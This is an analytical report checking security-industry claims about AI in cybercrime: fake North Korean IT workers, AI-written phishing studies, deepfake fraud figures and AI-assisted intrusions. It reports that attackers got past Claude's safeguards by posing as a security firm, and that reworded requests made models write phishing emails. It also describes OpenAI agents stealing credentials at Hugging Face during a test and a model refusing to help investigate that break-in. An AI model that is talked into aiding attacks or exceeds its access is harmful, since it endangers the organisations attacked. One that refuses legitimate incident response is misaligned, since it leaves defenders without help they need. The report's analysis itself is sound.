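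| 2025 | Up 109% | Incidents, apparently of all kinds | CrowdStrike analysts |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 44% | Share of all intrusions against technology companies | CrowdStrike analysts |

A 220% increase to 320 companies implies about 100 in the year to June 2024, which matches the press office's figure. Other figures are harder to reconcile. Nearly 40% of 304 is about 120 insider cases in 2024, yet CrowdStrike had warned more than 200 companies by the end of that year. It may have sent some of the warnings before 2024, or to companies where its threat hunters never handled an incident.

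The best-known figure, more than 320, probably refers to companies, since the analysts, the blog and the press release all say so. CyberScoop, however, reported that CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 "incidents", which could mean fewer companies if some had hired more than one operative.

The 220% rise may partly reflect a better search. CrowdStrike says its teams have been "relentlessly tracking" these workers since 2024, so the year to June 2025 was the first to fall entirely within that effort. Some of the impostors found that year may have been in place earlier. CrowdStrike will also miss some impostors, because it mainly sees its own customers and because there are few signs of North Korea when a freelancer in Lagos does the work.

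Neither of CrowdStrike's main statistics since then is a count of companies. If the 109% increase applies to the 304 incidents of 2024, the group was responsible for about 635 incidents in 2025. That total also includes malware incidents, so it doesn't show how many were false hires.

That malware accounted for most of the group's incidents in 2024. A supposed recruiter would send a software developer a coding test with malicious code hidden in it. In early 2026 the group tried a version of this tactic on cryptocurrency companies. It shared programming projects that ran hidden commands as soon as a developer opened them in an AI-based code editor, CrowdStrike's analysts found.

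In September 2026 the FBI and foreign partners described a similar operation by a North Korean group they call WaterPlum, which had infected at least 30,000 devices and sent $10.71 million in cryptocurrency to North Korea. WaterPlum also used AI face swaps, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026). It probably overlaps with FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, since the article links it to BeaverTail, malware that CrowdStrike considers characteristic of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The infected devices belonged to people looking for work, so they shouldn't be added to the number of companies that hired a false employee.

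### Court cases and official estimates

American prosecutors count the employers in individual conspiracies, which provides some check on CrowdStrike's numbers. SecurityWeek reports that in an earlier case, prosecutors accused two North Koreans and three helpers of obtaining work from over 64 American companies between 2018 and 2024. According to the Justice Department (2026), the Ohio indictment describes more than 70 employers and about $3 million between 2019 and July 2025. That is roughly $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs must have been short, part-time or badly paid. Infiltrating many companies therefore doesn't necessarily bring in much money.

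According to the department's summary of the Ohio indictment, the workers got hired with stolen or invented documents, tools that hid their locations, and help from Americans. The summary doesn't mention AI, but the workers may still have used it. Prosecutors have to prove fraud and identity theft, and showing that a chatbot helped with a résumé would add little to their case.

The US Treasury's estimate of revenue is much larger. It says that IT worker schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), gives $800 million "annually", which is probably the same estimate without the year. At $43,000 per company, that total would require more than 18,000 employers.

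This calculation is crude, because one indictment may not be typical and the Treasury's estimate may include freelance work outside the United States. But the FBI says there are thousands of workers, many of whom may hold several jobs. If the Treasury's estimate is even roughly right, CrowdStrike's 320 companies are a small fraction of those the workers have entered.

These sources are not fully independent. The law firms repeat government figures, and the Justice Department uses CrowdStrike's name for the group and worked with the company on the case described next. The sources agree that the scheme is large and relies on stolen identities and paid helpers, but CrowdStrike remains the main source for the claim that AI is used throughout it.

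### The October 2026 operation

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. The FBI had taken action at more than 40 known or suspected laptop farms in Texas homes between 21 and 25 September, as part of Operation Lonestar Roundup. CrowdStrike (2026) said it had helped the FBI disrupt "several laptop farms".

The announcement combined two cases. The 14 defendants, the 70 employers and the $3 million all belong to the Ohio indictment, while the seized devices come from the Texas operation. The department didn't answer when a reporter asked whether the two were connected, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026). The line beneath the headline of Otto's article merges the two cases, crediting the Texas operation with uncovering the $3 million scheme.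 The government hasn't said how many companies had sent laptops to the Texas homes.

CrowdStrike wrote, in a passage that Otto quotes, that disrupting a laptop farm "will likely only yield a limited impact", mostly in the area of the raid. In early 2025 its analysts had predicted that the group would carry on, partly because the previous year's indictments had done so little to stop it. American authorities raided nearly 30 farms in 2025, Greig reports. The FBI says the workers have adapted by spreading their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that they lose less in a single raid. In Texas, agents seized fewer than five devices per address on average.

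## What do outside studies and official figures show about AI phishing, deepfake fraud and intrusion?

Outside checks on CrowdStrike's claims have to come from experiments, complaints to the police, other companies' breach records and the firms that run AI models. These sources provide different evidence. For example, an experiment can show that an AI-written email fools people, but not how many criminals send such emails or how much they steal.

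### Phishing

CrowdStrike wrote in its 2025 Global Threat Report that 54% of people clicked on phishing messages written by an LLM, compared with 12% for "likely human-written" ones. Both figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers. The researchers recruited people around universities, offered them $5 and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked a link.

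| Type of email | How the researchers produced it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | Adapted from spam in their own inboxes | 12% |
| Human experts | One message for the whole group, offering research work | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate message for each person, after an AI search for public information about them | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

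The 12% group therefore received lightly edited spam. It mentioned a research seminar, and the researchers had toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it, but they tailored it no further. Human experts who tailored their message to the audience did as well as the AI. CrowdStrike compared a carefully targeted email with a generic one, which misleadingly suggests that AI caused the difference.

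Even the tie between AI and experts is uncertain. In a group of 25, one person's click changes the rate by four percentage points, so the two methods could tie by chance even if one were 20 points better. The experts also wrote a single email for everybody and might have done better with individual ones. The researchers measured clicks, which are only the first step towards stealing a password.

The AI's clear advantage was cost. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per person doing the same work by hand for four targets. The AI did it for about four cents, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers calculated that automation could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times more profitable, although this estimate comes from a model of criminals' incentives, not records of their income.

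The experiment is now two years old, and the model that wrote the emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is far behind today's models. Newer research doesn't always measure clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers showed one group three AI-written emails and another group three real phishing emails from an industry database. Each group also saw two harmless messages. The researchers asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails seemed, because testing the emails on the people they targeted would raise "substantial ethical concerns". These ratings show whether a message looks plausible, but Heiding and colleagues point out that people are more alert when asked to judge an email than when clearing an inbox.

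Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, is the broadest source on how phishing affects real organisations. It covers more than 22,000 breaches. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of them, the same share as a year earlier. Yet attackers clearly use AI for phishing. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had banned, and phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted methods they had sought for getting into a network. Verizon's analysts suggested that AI helps less experienced groups write better English, but that this may not be enough to fool more people.

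A flat share can hide a rising number, since other methods of breaking in may also have become more common. Verizon also changed its sample, collecting much more data in bulk on ransomware and extortion. Its breach records don't cover fraud against individuals, where the analysts thought AI might have had more success.

The FBI counts fraud against individuals, but its phishing figures are erratic. It received about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, and 191,561 in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Over the same two years, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Changes in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, may explain much of this. Only 803 of the phishing complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

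Deception by phone may be a bigger problem for employers than deception by email. In 35 simulated attacks by text, voice and similar means, Verizon found a median success rate 40% higher than by email. Verizon's press office, like CrowdStrike's, seems to have altered its analysts' findings. It wrote in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that "mobile social engineering success is up 40%", as if the rate had risen over time. Neither version of the figure measures the effect of synthetic voices.

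### Deepfakes

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong, where police disclosed in February 2024 that a finance employee of a multinational company had paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call. The employee had suspected phishing on receiving a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. But the call then appeared to include the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

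The fraud shows how a deepfake can persuade someone to trust a message they had suspected, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The FBI's figures give some idea. In 2025 it received 22,364 "AI related" complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. This was the first year for which the FBI detailed such losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so the figures don't yet show a trend.

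The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI at all, so these figures cover more than deepfakes. They include scams that used chatbot-written text, and could also include a fraudster who used no AI but promised profits from AI trading software. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. According to the FBI, these scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to imitate celebrities on video.

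AI-related losses from frauds that more closely resemble the Hong Kong case are much smaller. Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, cost victims $3 billion in 2025. Only $30 million of that came from complaints that mentioned AI, not much more than the Hong Kong theft alone. Victims also lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, which use a relative's cloned voice.

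The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap is because investment scams, which are unusually expensive for victims, are more common among the complaints that mention AI.

The FBI's figures probably understate the share of fraud that involves AI. The bureau says many victims don't realise AI may have played a part. Victims of more convincing deepfakes are less likely to mention AI in a complaint, so better technology could lower the count. Some victims will wrongly blame AI for an ordinary scam, but probably fewer than those who fail to notice it.

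Figures for financial losses also leave out some of the harm. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online job interviews, which resembles the fake IT workers' scheme. It says the direct losses appear small because the applicants usually want to get into a company's network.

### Intrusion

The best-documented case of attackers using AI to carry out most of an intrusion is described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The attackers persuaded Claude that they were a security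 firm testing its defences, and Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

That percentage is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the AI did, and it doesn't measure how well the AI did it. Anthropic also sells Claude, the model the attackers used, but it could see their instructions, a kind of evidence that CrowdStrike usually lacks.

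For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave the espionage group behind the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because its AI agent linked the stages of an attack and made decisions along the way.

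Most of the other users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to hide files or code from security tools. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, the step that breakout time measures. Attackers may use other models for this step, or reach it faster with tools that AI helped them write.

Over the year, the share of banned users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They saw more people of low and middling skill using AI during live operations, which supports Kurtz's warning about skill. But they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise, and their score measures how worrying someone's use of AI is, not whether an attack succeeded. In the data that Anthropic gave Verizon, which cover almost the same period, fewer than 1%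 of users were rated high or critical, so nearly all the growth must have been in the medium category.

Verizon's analysts used the same data to check whether AI was enabling unfamiliar kinds of attack. For each technique a banned user sought help with, they counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. They concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". CrowdStrike's analysts had reached a similar conclusion in February.

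One large change in Verizon's breach records fits Kurtz's 2023 forecast about AI and software flaws. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in. Verizon's press office linked the change to AI, saying AI had cut the time attackers need from months to hours.

The analysts' figures suggest other causes too. The typical organisation had 16 critical flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and took 43 days to fix one completely, up from 32. Of the flaws under almost daily attack, 80% had been public since before 2024, and attackers don't need AI to exploit a flaw that a company has left open for two years. But as Verizon notes in its press release, the data predate the latest AI models.

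More recent assessments describe faster progress by attackers. Google's threat intelligence group publishes one every few months. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, the group was writing of "industrial-scale application". The September edition's subtitle was "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the November edition's was "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

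Google has also found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw before a fix exists. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and this was the first such case it had identified, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented this.

On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent toolkits. CrowdStrike had described an ARTEX campaign earlier that month, and Google separately supports the claim that attackers are using the toolkit. But Google, like CrowdStrike, sells security. It announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that promotes a product based on its Gemini models.

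Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no such product to promote, reaches a similar view. In May 2025 it judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would let more states and other groups carry out AI-enabled intrusions. Its 2026 guidance is more urgent. According to a summary in the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, AI is already making it easier and faster to find and exploit weaknesses, though it may greatly help defenders later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also describes rapid progress by AI agents in realistic attack tests. These statements cover AI's abilities and likely effects, and don't estimate how many attacks already involve it.

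### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 stole credentials and gained administrator access to several internal systems, but they were only trying to pass a test. According to CRN, Kurtz told his Fal.Con audience that Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense", and concluded that attackers would inevitably use similar agents without such limits.

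The first part of his argument is persuasive. By his account, Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity but didn't raise a strong enough alarm to bring in the administrators, and an intruder with that much access could have done serious harm. His argument is weaker when it moves from OpenAI's models to the ones criminals use. An AI company can test its most advanced models before anyone else has them, whereas criminals mostly depend on publicly available models, many of which have safeguards. Kurtz himself gave an example of how strict these safeguards can be, saying that an AI model refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in.

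Safeguards don't stop everyone, however. The espionage group got past Claude's by lying about its purpose, and Heiding and colleagues got most models to write phishing emails by rewording the request. The espionage campaign took place about a year before Kurtz's keynote, so at least one group was using agents well before the Hugging Face incident. The ARTEX cases suggest that others are now using them too. Kurtz's inference is therefore sound as a prediction about the direction of attacks, but the incident doesn't show how quickly agents as capable as OpenAI's will reach ordinary criminals.

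### Is there an outside figure to compare with "almost half"?

No outside source provides a close equivalent of Kurtz's figure. The available figures count different things:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz | The month before 2 December 2026 | Attacks tracked by CrowdStrike | "Almost half" |
| FBI | 2025 | Complaints about all internet crime | 2.2% |
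| FBI | 2025 | Complaints about data breaches | 1.5% |
| FBI | 2025 | Complaints about ransomware | 0.4% |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Malicious accounts banned by Anthropic | 100%, by selection |

The FBI's ransomware figure represents 16 of 3,611 complaints, and Kurtz's share is roughly a hundred times larger. A ransomware victim sees locked files and a demand for money but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot, so the gap doesn't show that Kurtz exaggerated a hundredfold. AI use may also have grown considerably between 2025 and late 2026.

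Verizon's analysts had the same difficulty and turned to Anthropic because they wondered whether attackers' use of AI would "even be notable or visible from an organization's perspective". Everyone in Anthropic's records used AI, so the records can't show what proportion of attackers do.

An independent estimate would have to match break-ins to the requests attackers made to AI models. Verizon has some of the data on break-ins, and Anthropic has some of the data on requests. But Verizon's breach records are anonymous, so its analysts can't match a banned Claude account to a particular victim.
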